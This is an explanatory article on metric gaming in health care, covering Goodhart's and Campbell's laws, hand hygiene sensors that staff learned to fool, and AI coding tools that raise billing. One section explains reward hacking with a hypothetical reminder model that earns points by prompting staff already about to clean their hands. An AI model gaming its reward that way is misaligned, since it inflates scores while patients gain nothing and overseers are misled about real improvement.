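# Metric gaming in AI-driven health quality improvement

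## What does it mean to game a health measure?

Metric gaming in health care means raising a measured score without advancing the goal behind it. For example, a hospital that wants fewer infections may track how often its staff clean their hands. Staff game this measure if they raise the recorded figure without cleaning their hands more often. The practice is much older than computers, but it has taken new forms as hospitals, insurers and digital health companies use algorithms to watch staff, draft medical records and decide when to prompt a patient, because software doing any of these jobs can affect a score that someone wants to raise.

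Gaming usually arises in quality improvement, the routine by which health organisations try to do their work better. A programme picks something to measure, sets a target, changes how people work and then measures again. A ward might find that staff clean their hands on 60% of the occasions that call for it, aim for 90%, put a dispenser beside every bed and count again some months later. The programme's true goal is the result it exists to achieve, here fewer infections. Because the true goal is hard to observe, the programme records and pursues a proxy measure, here the rate of hand cleaning. A target is more than a measure, and *Beyond Targets*, a commentary on emergency care in New Zealand, describes it as an outside constraint that uses the measure to promote an aim but seldom expresses that aim directly. For example, people who set a six-hour limit on emergency waits do not want every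 patient to wait six hours.

### Process and outcome measures

Writers on health care quality usually sort measures into structure, process and outcome, a scheme Avedis Donabedian proposed in the 1960s. Salampessy, Portrait and colleagues illustrate it with surgery in *On the correlation between outcome indicators and the structure and process indicators* (2021). Having a protocol for antibiotics is structure, giving the antibiotics as the protocol requires is process, and the absence of a wound infection afterwards is outcome. A process measure shows whether staff carried out a recommended action, and an outcome measure shows what happened to patients.

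The people who pay for care measure its processes more often than the outcomes patients care about. Welch, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of Current Performance Measures Included in Selected Medicare Payment Programs*, examined 24 programmes of Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people. They found 618 measures, of which 323 (52%) were process measures and 163 (26%) were outcome measures. Most of the 618 (77%) belonged to programmes that pay by performance. Half belonged to a single programme whose participants choose at least six measures from a long list, which leaves some room to choose flattering ones. Outcome measures may be becoming more common. In the 2021 edition of CMS's *National Impact Assessment of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services*, a series of reports from the agency that runs Medicare, they made up 46% of the total, up from 39% in 2015.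 These percentages are not directly comparable with those of Welch and colleagues, who covered different programmes and counted patient-reported and intermediate outcomes separately.

There are good reasons to measure processes rather than outcomes. Process measures give results sooner. *Lessons learned in the development of process quality indicators for cancer care*, on work in Japan, notes that the usual outcome in cancer care is five-year survival, and few managers can wait that long to learn whether a change worked. Processes also happen more often, which makes the statistics stronger. A ward has hundreds of occasions for hand cleaning for every infection. Processes are also easier to attribute to one provider. *Developing quality indicators for physician-staffed emergency medical services* points out that a patient whom an emergency doctor treats at the roadside then passes through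 many other units, each of which may affect the long-term result. Lovaglio (2012), in *Benchmarking Strategies for Measuring the Quality of Healthcare*, adds that a poor process score shows what to do (use the treatment more often), whereas a hospital with a high death rate has to work out what went wrong. Saver, Martin and colleagues (2015), in *Care that Matters*, give a less flattering explanation, arguing that payers may choose measures because they are easy to collect rather than because evidence ties them to better health.

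Salampessy and colleagues tested how good a proxy process scores are for outcomes, using public data from about 78 Dutch hospitals a year from 2011 to 2018. They looked at whether hospitals with better structure and process scores for breast cancer, bowel cancer and hip replacement also had better outcomes in the same year. Only 27 of 204 tests were statistically significant. Better scores went with better outcomes in 16 of those and with worse outcomes in the other 11. Chance alone would produce about ten significant results at the usual 5% threshold.

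The processes can still be useful. Experiments on individual patients support many of them, and a hospital's outcomes depend on much more than the few actions on a list. Poor outcomes can also lead to better processes, as when a hospital with many wound infections tightens its antibiotic routine. Salampessy and colleagues list gaming as one of several possible explanations, but their data cannot isolate it. Still, a hospital's process score alone may be a poor guide to how its patients fare.

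Outcome measures can be gamed too. CMS stopped using patients' pain scores in setting hospital payments because of growing concern that the scores encouraged doctors to over-prescribe opioids (Venkatesh, Raza and colleagues, 2022, *Leveraging reimbursement strategies to guide value-based adoption and utilization of medical AI*). Clinics can also improve their outcome scores by choosing patients who are likely to do well anyway.

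### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. His law holds that a pattern seen reliably in past data is likely to break down once policymakers try to use it for control. The best-known version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article about audit in British universities.

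Donald Campbell, an American social scientist who studied how governments evaluate their programmes, proposed a similar law. He argued that the more decision-makers rely on an indicator, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. In one of his examples, teaching contractors whose pay depended on pupils' gains in a test taught them the answers to the test questions. This made the test a poor measure of learning and also made the teaching worse.

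The two laws are often treated as one, but Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, separates them. Campbell saw participants exploiting a metric. Goodhart saw an inference break down because the rules had changed, and that can happen with nobody cheating. Suppose that wards with busy dispensers have always had few infections, partly because careful staff also keep equipment clean. A hospital that orders every other ward to use its dispensers more will get busier dispensers, and it may get little of the carefulness that used to come with them. (Theorists have since divided such failures into several formal kinds.)

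### One ward, four explanations

In a hypothetical hospital ward, people should clean their hands on 100 occasions a day. The compliance rate, the share of those occasions on which electronic counters on the dispensers record hand cleaning, is 60%. Six months later the rate is 90%. The rise could have happened in four different ways.

| What happened | Hands cleaned, before | Hands cleaned, after | Recorded rate, before | Recorded rate, after |
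|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement: staff clean their hands more often | 60 | 90 | 60% | 90% |
| Metric gaming: staff tap the dispenser and walk on | 60 | 60 | 60% | 90% |
| Honest correction: a sink gets its first counter | 90 | 90 | 60% | 90% |
| Measurement error: a faulty counter registers passing trolleys | 60 | 60 | 60% | 90% |

Only real improvement means staff more often have clean hands when they treat patients. In an honest correction, staff had already been washing on 90 occasions, but 30 of those were at a sink that wasn't monitored, so the new figure is more accurate than the old one. A manager who mistook that rise for gaming would wrongly accuse the ward's staff.

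Gaming and the faulty counter produce the same numbers in every column, so they must differ in their cause. Staff tapped the dispenser because the rate mattered to somebody, whereas the trolleys would have tripped the counter even if nobody had set a target. Gaming does not require intent to deceive. A nurse who taps the dispenser and walks on may think of it as satisfying a machine, and a computer model can raise a score without improving care or intending anything.

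Chance is another kind of error, and it matters most when counts are small. If the ward's real rate were still 60%, an observer who watched ten of the hundred occasions, picked at random, would see nine or ten cleanings about 4% of the time. Lovaglio recommends ruling out chance, differences between patients and differences in how hospitals collect data before attributing a change to better care, and calls this "diagnosis through exclusion". Gaming can cause the last two, because staff and managers can alter how the data are produced and clinics can alter which patients they take.

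Real cases usually mix gaming with real improvement. The ward might gain ten real hand cleanings and twenty taps with no cleaning. In *When Metrics Replace Values*, Chhabra (2026) discusses a measure that US hospitals report, the share of emergency patients who leave before a clinician has seen them. Some departments have lowered it by stationing clinicians in the waiting room, where a brief evaluation makes a patient technically "seen", although most then go back to waiting. Chhabra treats this as gaming but accepts that such changes can bring some clinical benefit. That seems right, because a clinician in the waiting room will occasionally spot someone who cannot wait.

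The possibility of gaming is not a reason to dismiss every improvement in a measure. CMS estimated in 2018 that improvements on its measures corresponded to about 12,000 fewer deaths following hospital stays for heart attack between 2008 and 2015, and to 840,000 fewer pressure ulcers among nursing home residents between 2011 and 2015. But the agency derived these estimates from the improved rates, so any gaming of the rates would also inflate the estimated benefit. Deaths are hard to fake, but a nursing home has more control over whether a sore is recorded.

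### Where gaming enters

Gaming can start with the people a programme measures, the institution that reports the figures, or a model in training, and the algorithm's role differs in each case.

When the people being measured do the gaming, the algorithm is the measuring device, such as a sensor in a soap dispenser or a camera with software that classifies movements as hand cleaning or not. People monitored by such a device learn what it registers and can then trigger it without cleaning their hands. This works even if the device is accurate, because a perfect count of dispenser presses doesn't show whether anyone cleaned their hands.

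An institution also controls what goes into the record, and can use that control to improve its rate. Suppose the imaginary ward still cleans hands on 60 occasions out of 100, but administrators decide that 33 of the 40 misses were emergencies to which the rule does not apply. The rate becomes 60 out of 67, or about 90%, though nobody on the ward has changed what they do. Real reporting rules can also allow this kind of adjustment. *Examining organisational responses to performance-based financial incentive systems*, a study of flu vaccination among staff of England's National Health Service, observes that a hospital could count nurses in training among the vaccinated but leave them out of the denominator. The study treats manipulation as a possibility it cannot ignore, but does not claim to have found any. Saver and colleagues describe how a practice can instead enlarge the denominator by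 adding patients who only just qualify as having diabetes or high blood pressure. Those patients' conditions are easy to control, so the share of all patients who meet the target goes up.

Sometimes record-keeping improves without any improvement in care. *Selecting effective incentive structures in health care* cites an experiment by Roski and colleagues in large medical practices, where bonus payments were associated with more frequent recording of patients' tobacco use but no increase in advice to quit. Software can change records too, by drafting consultation notes or searching a patient's file for diagnoses that nobody entered. Gaming is hardest to tell from honest correction here, because the institution's score rises whether the tool adds a real illness that was missing from the file or a doubtful one.

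A model in training differs because the algorithm itself is optimized for the score. Such a model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Its developers train it instead of writing rules for every situation. They let the model act, score the result with a number called the reward, and run a procedure that adjusts those numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. After many rounds, the model tends to do whatever earned reward during training. (Models that make predictions usually learn by reducing an error figure instead, but the logic is the same.) The true goal affects the model only as far as the scoring rule captures it. Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its reward in ways that don't advance the true goal or that set it back.

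Suppose the hospital installs a model that reminds staff on the ward to clean their hands. It can send at most 40 reminders a day, so as not to annoy them, and it gets one point whenever someone cleans their hands within a minute of a reminder. Of 100 occasions in a day when staff should clean their hands, they would do so unprompted on 60 and forget on 40. When they would have forgotten, a reminder works one time in four. If the model sends its reminders on those 40 occasions, it scores 10 points and produces 10 extra hand cleanings. If it reminds people who are already about to clean their hands, it scores 40 points and changes nothing. Training will push it towards the second strategy, because the developers wanted extra cleanings but wrote a rule that rewards any cleaning after a reminder.

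Process measures appeal to developers for the same reasons they appeal to managers. Training a model requires many scores, each available soon after the action it rates, and a hand-hygiene dispenser can supply them all day. A model can learn very little from an infection that appears a week later and that any of a dozen people might have caused. A developer who wants to reduce infections therefore has a practical reason to reward a process measure instead. Payment could add a commercial reason. Venkatesh and colleagues discuss proposals for insurers to pay for medical AI according to its effect on quality metrics. They support the idea where the metrics are carefully designed, but cite Goodhart's law as a difficulty. Under such a scheme, a better score on a single metric might benefit both the developer and the hospital and also increase the model's reward.

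The evidence for these three kinds of gaming is uneven. People gamed measures and institutions gamed their reports long before either had algorithms to help, and both are well documented. There is much less direct evidence that models in working health systems have hacked their rewards.

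## What happened when sensors and cameras began to score hand hygiene?

Hospital staff have described to researchers how they satisfied a hand hygiene sensor without cleaning their hands. These accounts are direct evidence that people game automated measures, but they are hard to quantify. The same sensors also missed real cleanings, gave false alarms and counted different occasions than a human auditor would, so a device's score can be much too high even on a ward where nobody cheats.

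### How a device infers that someone should have cleaned their hands

A hand hygiene compliance rate is the number of recorded cleanings divided by the number of opportunities, the occasions that call for cleaning. The World Health Organization (WHO) defines these opportunities as five moments: (1) before touching a patient, (2) before an aseptic task such as inserting a catheter, (3) after a risk of contact with body fluids, (4) after touching a patient, and (5) after touching the patient's surroundings. A device has to infer these moments from something easier to detect, whereas an auditor in the room can judge most of them by eye.

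*Electronic Monitoring Systems for Hand Hygiene* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 73 studies of systems that monitor compliance. The simplest device is a counter inside a dispenser, which records presses but not the occasions when staff should clean their hands. To calculate a compliance rate, hospitals that use one have to estimate the number of occasions from something else, such as the number of patients on the ward. A motion sensor at the door provides a rough count, because a server can treat every entry or exit as an occasion and check whether anyone pressed a dispenser within a set time. Tracking systems, the most common type in the review, do much the same for individuals, who wear a badge or bracelet. Cameras record far more, but a person or a program still has to classify what they show.

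| Device | What counts as an opportunity | What counts as a performance | WHO moments covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispenser counter | Nothing (the hospital estimates a total) | A press | None individually |
| Dispenser counter with door sensor | Someone enters or leaves a room | A press within a set time | Rough stand-in for 1, 4 and 5 |
| Badge or bracelet | The wearer enters or leaves a bed area | Use of a linked dispenser, alcohol near the badge, or time spent at a sink | Mostly 1 and 4 |
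| Camera over a bed | Contact with the patient or equipment | A press on a linked dispenser | Mostly 1, 4 and 5 |
| Camera over a sink | Nothing | A sequence of hand movements | None (it scores technique) |

The doorway rule both overcounts and undercounts. A doctor who walks in, asks a question and leaves without touching anything has had two opportunities by the sensor's count and none by the WHO's. A nurse who handles a urine bottle and then changes a dressing at the same bedside has passed moments 3 and 2, but the sensor registers neither. Some badge systems can monitor individual beds in an open bay. *Introduction of an electronic monitoring system for monitoring compliance* (Cheng, Tai and colleagues, 2011) describes one tried in a Hong Kong intensive care unit, but it covered only moments 1 and 4. That limit matters because moment 2 comes just before the tasks in which germs on a hand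 can most directly enter a patient's body.

Most of these devices also do not measure how well people clean their hands. *Artificial Intelligence and Hand Hygiene Accuracy*, a study of dental practices, points out that human audits, too, have mostly counted the moments and seldom checked the six steps of technique that the WHO recommends.

### The trouble with human observers

Hospitals had good reasons to want automated monitoring. A human auditor sees very few of the occasions for hand hygiene on a ward (1.3% in one study), and people clean their hands more when they know someone is watching. This change in behaviour, called the Hawthorne effect, can be large. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* (Casaroto, Generoso and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2009 project in which US hospitals reported 85% compliance from direct observation and 48% from more accurate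 methods.

Casaroto and colleagues tried to measure the effect in two rooms of an intensive care unit in São Paulo. An infrared camera filmed each room, a machine learning program identified contact between staff and the patient or equipment, and the system matched those contacts with presses on the alcohol dispensers. Doctors who were not on clinical duty also made short visits to count by eye. During these visits, they recorded 64.7% compliance (313 of 484 opportunities) and the electronic system recorded 70.6% (346 of 490). When no observer was there, the system recorded 40.3% (10,642 of 26,421).

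The fairest comparison is between the system's two figures, 70.6% and 40.3%, because the same equipment produced both. The system did not count soap, but this could explain the 30-point gap only if staff used much more soap when alone, and alcohol gel made up over 90% of hand cleaning in the unit. Casaroto and colleagues attribute the gap to the Hawthorne effect.

The doctors observed covertly, and as far as they knew the staff never learned about the audit. If so, this was not quite the usual Hawthorne effect. But the doctors' presence might still have made most people more careful, because they wore uniform, stood in the room, and told anyone who asked that they were looking for problems that needed correction. The difference in coverage could also have contributed. The doctors visited for up to 15 minutes a day, while the camera recorded all day, including times when an emergency or a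 faulty dispenser counter would have lowered the rate with no doctor there to notice. Faults were common, affecting the system almost half the time while the team was validating it. The true Hawthorne effect in those rooms may therefore be smaller than 30 points, though it would take a lot of faults to account for the whole difference.

Automatic monitoring also collects much more data. Hansen, Iversen and colleagues (2019), in *Automated hand hygiene monitoring increases the understanding of poor compliance behaviour*, followed 79 staff on two Danish wards and gathered the equivalent of 127,601 direct observations. Mean compliance was 46%, lower than most hospitals would get from a human auditor. Automatic monitoring is appealing because it can expose such poor compliance, provided that staff do not learn to game it.

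### Badges on an English ward

Dyson and Madeo (2017), in *Investigating the use of an electronic hand hygiene monitoring and prompt device*, studied staff at a large hospital in the north of England who had learned to game the monitor. The hospital gave badges to staff in two units, and a ceiling sensor detected when a wearer entered a bed area. If the wearer did not clean their hands, the badge flashed amber after 10 seconds, added a sound after 15, and flashed red with another sound after 20. The badge reacted to alcohol, so the wearer could turn it green again by passing a freshly gelled hand in front of it. The wearer could also turn it green by staying beneath a sensor above a sink for two minutes, which the system treated as handwashing.

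Dyson and Madeo compared three measures on one of the units, a medical ward with about 18 regular staff.

| Measure | 8 weeks before | 10 weeks with badges | 4 weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance seen by the infection control team | 73% | 83% | 73% |
| Compliance recorded by the device | not in use | 98–100% | not in use |
| Average order of alcohol gel | 4 litres | 10 litres | 2.5 litres |

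An independent researcher also interviewed 12 nurses, doctors and nursing assistants from the two units. Some had thought about manipulating the system, some had seen colleagues do it, and a minority admitted doing it themselves. One nursing assistant had put gel on other people's badges. A charge nurse described people who stood near a sink "and not necessarily do anything". A staff nurse had considered leaving the badge on a trolley or attaching it to a gel dispenser.

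By their own account, staff gamed the badges mainly because the badges were unreliable. Badges went off in corridors and kept flashing after people had used gel. They also prompted staff to clean their hands when it made no sense. A nursing assistant carrying a used urine bottle out of a room had to put it on the floor to go and gel. Staff said they did not want inaccurate or unfair data on their record, and they often gamed the badge when they thought it was wrong. Some of the faked cleanings therefore probably made up for real ones that the badges had missed. For example, a nurse who has washed properly and then dabs gel on a badge that did not detect it is correcting the record, though dishonestly.

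The badge also changed how staff cleaned their hands, without any cheating. Most interviewees said they were using more gel and less soap because the badge responded to gel more reliably. The timing rules alone would encourage this. A nurse who walked straight to a sink would see the badge turn red after 20 seconds, then have to stand there for well over another minute before it cleared. Yet the WHO recommends soap and water for visibly soiled hands. If staff used gel in those cases, the measure made their practice worse while their score stayed near 100%.

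### How much of the gap was gaming?

During the ten weeks with badges, the device's figure was 15 to 17 points above the auditors'. At least three things besides gaming could have contributed to this difference, so it may not measure the amount of gaming.

Chance is the easiest to deal with. Dyson and Madeo give two figures for the size of the audit, 38 to 100 opportunities a week in one place and about 50 a month in another. Even the smaller figure implies a margin of error of only about seven points on either side of 83%, which does not reach 98%. (It would, however, make the rise from 73% to 83% less certain, although the fall back to 73% afterwards suggests that the rise was real.)

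The device and the auditors may also have counted different occasions. The device registered only entries to and exits from patient areas, while the infection control team continued its usual audit, which Dyson and Madeo do not describe as confined to doorways. If entries and exits made up 60% of the occasions the auditors saw, and staff cleaned their hands on 99% of those but only 59% of the rest, the auditors would record 83% overall and the device would record 99%, without any gaming. These proportions are invented but not absurd, since a badge that prompts staff at the door should improve hand cleaning there but may do little for it at the bedside.

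At the other extreme, if every occasion in the audit was an entry or exit, then about 16 of every 99 hand cleanings the device recorded did not happen. Even then, the cause could be a mixture of gaming and sensor error. If staff behaved better in front of the auditors, the true rate was below 83% and the device overstated it by even more.

The gel orders are inconclusive. They rose by a factor of two and a half, while observed compliance rose by about a seventh. More hand cleaning can explain only part of the increase in orders. A switch from soap to gel probably explains much of the rest, but Dyson and Madeo did not measure soap. Orders are also an imperfect measure of use. Still, the increase suggests that staff did more than stand by sinks for ten weeks, and coating badges would have used very little of the extra gel.

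The badge seems to have produced a real improvement of around ten points while also overstating compliance. Staff reported gaming, but nobody knows how often it happened. Dyson and Madeo could see that something was wrong only because they also had measures that didn't come from the device, an approach that is useful well beyond hand hygiene.

### An observer who counted the same occasions

A study in Jerusalem helps distinguish sensor error from gaming. *Obstacles to the successful introduction of an electronic hand hygiene monitoring system* (Levin, Razon and colleagues, 2019) describes a 13-bed intensive care unit whose staff wore bracelets that communicated with sensors above the beds and on the dispensers. The bracelet vibrated if the wearer entered or left a patient's area without cleaning their hands. Staff received their own compliance rates in weekly text messages, and managers received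 everyone's rates in monthly reports.

The bracelet also contained a motion sensor that timed how long people rubbed their hands. The advice was to rub for more than 15 seconds, but the system accepted anything over three, so people could stop at four and still pass. Levin and colleagues do not report how many people did this, so the rule shows how a threshold can make gaming easy, but it is not evidence that anyone gamed it.

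The researchers trained an observer to count entries and exits, which the system was also meant to count, and compared the two counts over 44 one-hour periods.

| | Observer | Electronic system |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities | 613 | 372 |
| Performances | 487 | 330 |
| Performances per 100 opportunities | 79 | 89 |

The last row divides total performances by total opportunities. It is not a true compliance rate, because some cleanings did not belong to any opportunity. Levin and colleagues put the compliance seen by the observer at 65%. The system recorded fewer performances than the observer, so on balance it failed to credit staff for cleaning they had done. Its ratio was still ten points higher, because it missed an even larger share of the opportunities. Sensor error alone can therefore inflate a score by nearly as much as the gap on the English ward.

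The system's hourly counts matched the observer's reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.75 for opportunities and 0.60 for performances. (A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means none.) But the correlation between their weekly compliance rates was only 0.03. This is probably partly because a rate built from two noisy counts can be much noisier than either. There were also only 14 weekly points, too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Staff received the system's weekly rate on their phones, but there is no sign here that it reflected how often they had cleaned their hands.

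Of the 41 staff who filled in a questionnaire, 31 complained of inaccuracy and 21 reported low or very low satisfaction. Staff were enthusiastic at first but became unwilling to use the system, and the unit eventually removed it. Levin and colleagues fairly argue that the system was meant to prevent infection, not to measure staff, and that an inaccurate prompt might still do that. In the questionnaire, 31 of the 41 listed greater awareness or better compliance among its advantages. But Levin and colleagues also say that people who are being scored feel entitled to an accurate score, and that frustration with the errors became a major obstacle in itself. The English interviews suggest that inaccuracy can also lead to gaming, since staff there often gamed the badge because they thought it was wrong.

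Testing a device before installing it may not reveal these problems. Levin and colleagues cite a trial in which another badge system was 88.5% accurate in simulation but 50% accurate during real clinical work.

### Cameras that score technique

A camera that checks hand movements is harder to fool than a badge that responds to alcohol. Alcohol can get on a badge without anyone cleaning their hands, but the easiest way to make the right movements at a sink is more or less to wash. *The impact of automatic video auditing with real-time feedback* (Lacey, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes a study that put such cameras above all eight of its handwashing sinks on a surgical ward in Chelmsford, England. A screen displayed each step of the WHO technique with a red light that turned green when the person completed it. A wash passed only if every light turned green. The cameras faced straight down,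 so they did not record faces.

For the first ten days the cameras recorded without giving feedback, and 15.7% of washes passed. Over the next 64 days, with the screens on, 46% passed. Handwashing also rose from 0.91 to 2.25 washes per patient per day. When the researchers turned the feedback off for a final six days, the pass rate fell to 13.7% and the frequency to 1.15 washes per patient per day.

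The improvement in technique, at least, looks genuine. The program agreed with human reviewers about as well as they agreed with one another, and staff had little reason to cheat because the system was anonymous and brought no rewards or punishments. Some staff challenged each other to get a perfect score, while others ignored the screens.

It is less clear how much cleaner staff's hands became overall. The cameras did not count uses of alcohol gel or the occasions that called for cleaning, so some of the extra washing may have replaced gel. The opposite happened with the English badges, where gel replaced soap. In both cases, staff would have moved towards whatever the device rewarded. The standard for a pass was also strict. Lacey and colleagues cite evidence that even an incomplete version of the technique removes a good deal of the bacteria, so the benefit may have grown much less than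 the pass rate, which tripled.

### After the monitoring stopped

When the English ward stopped using badges, compliance fell back to its starting level, as technique did in Chelmsford. Both follow-ups were brief, and each covered a single ward. *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2017) used much more data, from 71 units in 42 US hospitals over three and a half years. Staff wore badges that recorded when they used a dispenser. Because the units switched the badges on at different times, the researchers could separate the effect of monitoring from general trends in hand hygiene.

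UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing*, an account of the research from the business school where one of the researchers later worked, reports that dispenser use rose from 28.4 times per bed per day in the 17 days before monitoring to 46 at launch. Workers without badges showed no change. Dispenser use kept rising until the twentieth month and then declined. After three years it had returned to its level in the first month of monitoring, which was still well above the level before the badges arrived.

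Nine units then stopped monitoring individuals but left the dispenser counters running, according to a 2015 conference abstract by Staats and colleagues. Average dispenser use in these units was 35 a day before monitoring began and 28.4 after it ended, so staff appear to have used the dispensers less than if the hospital had never monitored them. The researchers suggest that external pressure had "crowded out" people's own motivation to clean their hands.

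Gaming could explain part of a fall in dispenser use after monitoring ends. If some people had been pressing dispensers only to register on the system, they would have stopped once nobody was recording them. But this could only return use to its earlier level, not push it a fifth below, so crowding out, or something like it, remains a better explanation for the lower figure. Lacey and colleagues mention two other possible reasons for the relapse on their own ward. Staff may have come to rely on the technology to remind them, or they may have taken its removal as a sign that managers no longer cared.

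However, the nine units are a weak basis for a general rule because they were not a random sample. A hospital that abandons a monitoring programme may have new managers, a tight budget or a staff revolt, any of which could reduce hand hygiene by itself. The evidence for the initial rise is much stronger than the evidence for the later fall below the starting point.

### What staff do with a system they distrust

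Putting gel on a badge adds a false hand cleaning to the numerator of the compliance rate. Staff can also reduce the denominator, the number of recorded opportunities for hand cleaning, by leaving the badge in a drawer or moving the sensor that marks out a patient's area. In *Healthcare staff perceptions of an electronic hand hygiene monitoring system*, Elliott, Fetibegovic and colleagues (2024) found that, a year after a university hospital in Syracuse, New York, introduced badges, some staff chose not to wear them and some removed or relocated the sensors. Either action makes the system's data less complete, but whether it also raises the compliance rate depends on which occasions go missing. Elliott and colleagues do not establish that anyone did this to improve the score, and staff who object to being tracked might do the same things.

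Many staff objected to the system. The survey drew 1,273 complete responses, 669 of them from people who wore a badge or worked where the hospital used the system. Of these 669, 38% were neutral about it, 37% were negative, and 48% did not think it captured hand hygiene accurately. Over half (54%) said it had little or no influence on their habits. *Electronic hand hygiene monitoring systems* (Elliott, Shaw and colleagues, 2022), an earlier abstract on the same survey, reports that 27% said it had a significant influence. Nurses and doctors were far more likely to be negative than managers, who had less daily contact with the badges. The response rate was only 13.5%, so people with strong feelings may be over-represented. The hospital had also installed the system at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic, with little explanation.

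A surgical ward in Sweden had a better experience. Granqvist, Ahlstrom and colleagues (2024), in *Central aspects when implementing an electronic monitoring system for assessing hand hygiene*, interviewed 17 of the system's 23 users, who wore tags that registered their movements and their use of the dispensers. Some were sceptical at first but came to like the system more as they found they could influence it. For example, when people suspected that the new disinfectant was irritating their skin, the ward brought back the old one. Staff could see the group's results on a screen in the nurses' office and choose whether to receive their own.

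The comparison is limited because everyone who used the system on the Swedish ward had volunteered, and those most likely to resent a tag would never have worn one. The two hospitals also differed in how much say staff had, how much they knew about the system and how much help they got. Any of these differences could affect gaming, but neither study measured how much gaming took place. It seems reasonable to expect less gaming where people regard the device as their own tool, and the English interviews fit that expectation, but these studies do not demonstrate it.

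Digital feedback can also accompany improvement among willing users. AONL's *Digital feedback improves hand hygiene, study finds*, a news item from a US nursing leadership organisation, reports on 15 participants in a surgical unit whose average adherence rose from 37.9% to 52.5%. The final figure is low enough to be believable, because people trying hard to game the device would probably have scored higher.

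### The newer AI systems

Recent systems rely more heavily on machine learning to interpret video or movement. *Artificial intelligence for monitoring hand hygiene compliance in healthcare settings* (Lin, Lv and colleagues, 2026) covers 45 studies published up to September 2025, 24 of which used computer vision. Most were laboratory work or small pilots. Accuracy could be high in the conditions a model was trained for but poor elsewhere. In one intensive care unit, models trained on particular staff members identified handwashing steps with 95% accuracy, while models meant to work for anyone reached about 56%, because hand size and washing habits differ between people. Such errors would give staff the same grievance as the Jerusalem bracelets did, although they are not gaming.

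Lin and colleagues classed only one of the 45 studies as a broader real-world deployment. In a burn centre, a system of badges, dispenser sensors and cameras above the sinks followed 41 staff through 20,095 opportunities. Compliance rose from 58.5% to 80.5% once staff also received individual feedback each week. The automatic system's figures were about 12 points lower than those from manual observation, the opposite of the result on the English ward. This would be expected if automatic monitoring avoided some of the Hawthorne effect. However, the system covered only three of the WHO's five moments, and doctors improved less consistently than nurses and wore their badges less over time. Falling badge use can distort a compliance rate, because the people who stop wearing badges may well be those who clean their hands least.

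None of this evidence tests for gaming. Lin and colleagues describe no study that checked whether staff had learned to do what a camera would count as compliance, and they list unintended consequences as a subject for future research. They warn that feedback in a punitive workplace may produce "performative compliance". They also found that studies had rarely linked monitoring to infection data. Meanwhile, hospitals are adopting the technology. In September 2025 the McGill University Health Centre in Montreal announced that it would install an AI monitoring platform at one of its hospitals that autumn, beginning with hand hygiene (MUHC, 2025, *MUHC to implement perceptive AI platform*).

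Two recent evaluations of electronic monitoring looked at infections, though neither concerned an AI camera system. The more striking is a letter by Genovesi (2026), *Sustained Health Care–Associated Infection Reduction Among Electronic Hand Hygiene Monitoring System Clients*, on 25 US hospitals that use badges made by BioVigil. Infections in 2024 were on average 46.95% lower than in the year before each hospital adopted the badges, and they fell in 22 of the 25 hospitals. Infections are the right kind of outcome to examine because they are much closer to the true goal than any count of dispenser presses.

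The study's design is too weak to show that the badges caused the fall. Genovesi, who works for BioVigil, had no comparison group. Each baseline was a single year, and if hospitals tend to buy monitoring systems after a bad year, infections would often have fallen anyway. The average also gives a small hospital as much weight as a large one. One 25-bed hospital's infections rose by 50%, which meant two more cases, and three of the four hospitals with a 100% reduction also had 25 beds. Genovesi compares the result with national declines of 2% to 11%, but those are changes over one year, and several of the hospitals had used the badges for five years or more.

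The other evaluation, a thesis titled *Has the use of a digital hand hygiene monitoring tool been associated*, covered ten wards of a Cambodian hospital between 2022 and 2024. It found a decrease that was not statistically significant. The tool may have had no effect, or it may have had a useful one that ten wards were too few to detect.

The hospitals in Genovesi's letter recorded an average compliance of 91.25%. The BioVigil badge checks for sanitiser chemically, which should rule out credit for just standing near a dispenser, but the letter does not address whether putting gel on the badge would pass the check. It also does not compare the 91.25% with an independent count, the step that exposed the problem in England.

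## Does AI-assisted coding make patients look sicker on paper?

US hospitals are recording more complications and secondary illnesses than they used to, and insurers think AI is partly responsible. The insurers' data show diagnoses rising much faster than treatment at some hospitals, which suggests that at least part of the increase is metric gaming. However, the data do not identify which hospitals used AI. The best independent study looked at outpatient visits, not hospital stays. It found that doctors billed slightly more once they had AI to write their notes, but it could not establish whether the extra billing was justified.

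A hospital can make its patients look sicker more easily than staff could raise a hand hygiene score without cleaning their hands. The staff had to fool a sensor, but the hospital writes the record that insurers use to pay it and raters use to judge it.

### How one more diagnosis raises a payment

Medicare and many private insurers pay a US hospital a set price for each inpatient stay. The price depends on the stay's diagnosis-related group (DRG), a category based mostly on the patient's main illness or operation. Many DRGs have tiers. The price goes up if the patient also has a secondary diagnosis that counts as a "complication or comorbidity", such as anaemia from blood loss, and goes up further for a major one, such as septic shock. The higher tiers exist because sicker patients usually need more care.

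Suppose a hospital earns $15,000 for a bowel operation on a patient with no complications, and $20,000 if the patient also has anaemia from blood loss. If the patient was slightly anaemic and recovered without treatment, recording the anaemia would still add $5,000 to the payment. A second complication of the same grade would add nothing, because the payment tier depends on the most serious one.

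Hospitals often fail to collect this money. *Resident-Led Clinical Documentation Improvement in Cardiology* (Raut, Bajpai and Pamula, 2026) explains that coders may bill for a diagnosis only if the clinical team has clearly documented it, even when lab results make it obvious. Many hospitals therefore employ specialists who read charts and ask doctors to clarify what they wrote.

Two kinds of AI tool now do similar work much faster, and both can raise a hospital's payments without inventing anything. An ambient scribe listens to the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the note, which tends to make notes longer and more specific. A coding tool searches the notes, laboratory results and lists of past problems for more diagnoses the hospital could bill for. It can check every patient's blood count, which a human coder with a pile of charts may not do.

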